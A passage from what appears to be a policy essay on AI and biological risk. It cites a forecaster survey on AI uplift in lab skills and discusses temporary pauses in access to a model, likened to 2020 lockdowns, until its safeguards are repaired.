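Skill at such tests is only part of what an attacker needs. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports the institute's later survey of forecasters about a randomized trial of whether AI helps people with laboratory work. Most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large outbreak after seeing the results. They also thought that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement from AI, that chance would only double. Materials, equipment and motive presumably still limit what an attacker can do, which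 strengthens the case for screening DNA orders.

A model-wide control can also be temporary. Clymer and colleagues treat restricting access to a model as an extreme step for when the developer cannot repair its safeguards in time. Governments similarly used lockdowns when infections were rising too fast for other measures. The lockdowns of 2020 could slow infections until a vaccine arrived. A pause in access to an AI model needs a similar end point, such as a repair to its safeguards or to the systems it could attack, and the pause does less harm the sooner it ends.
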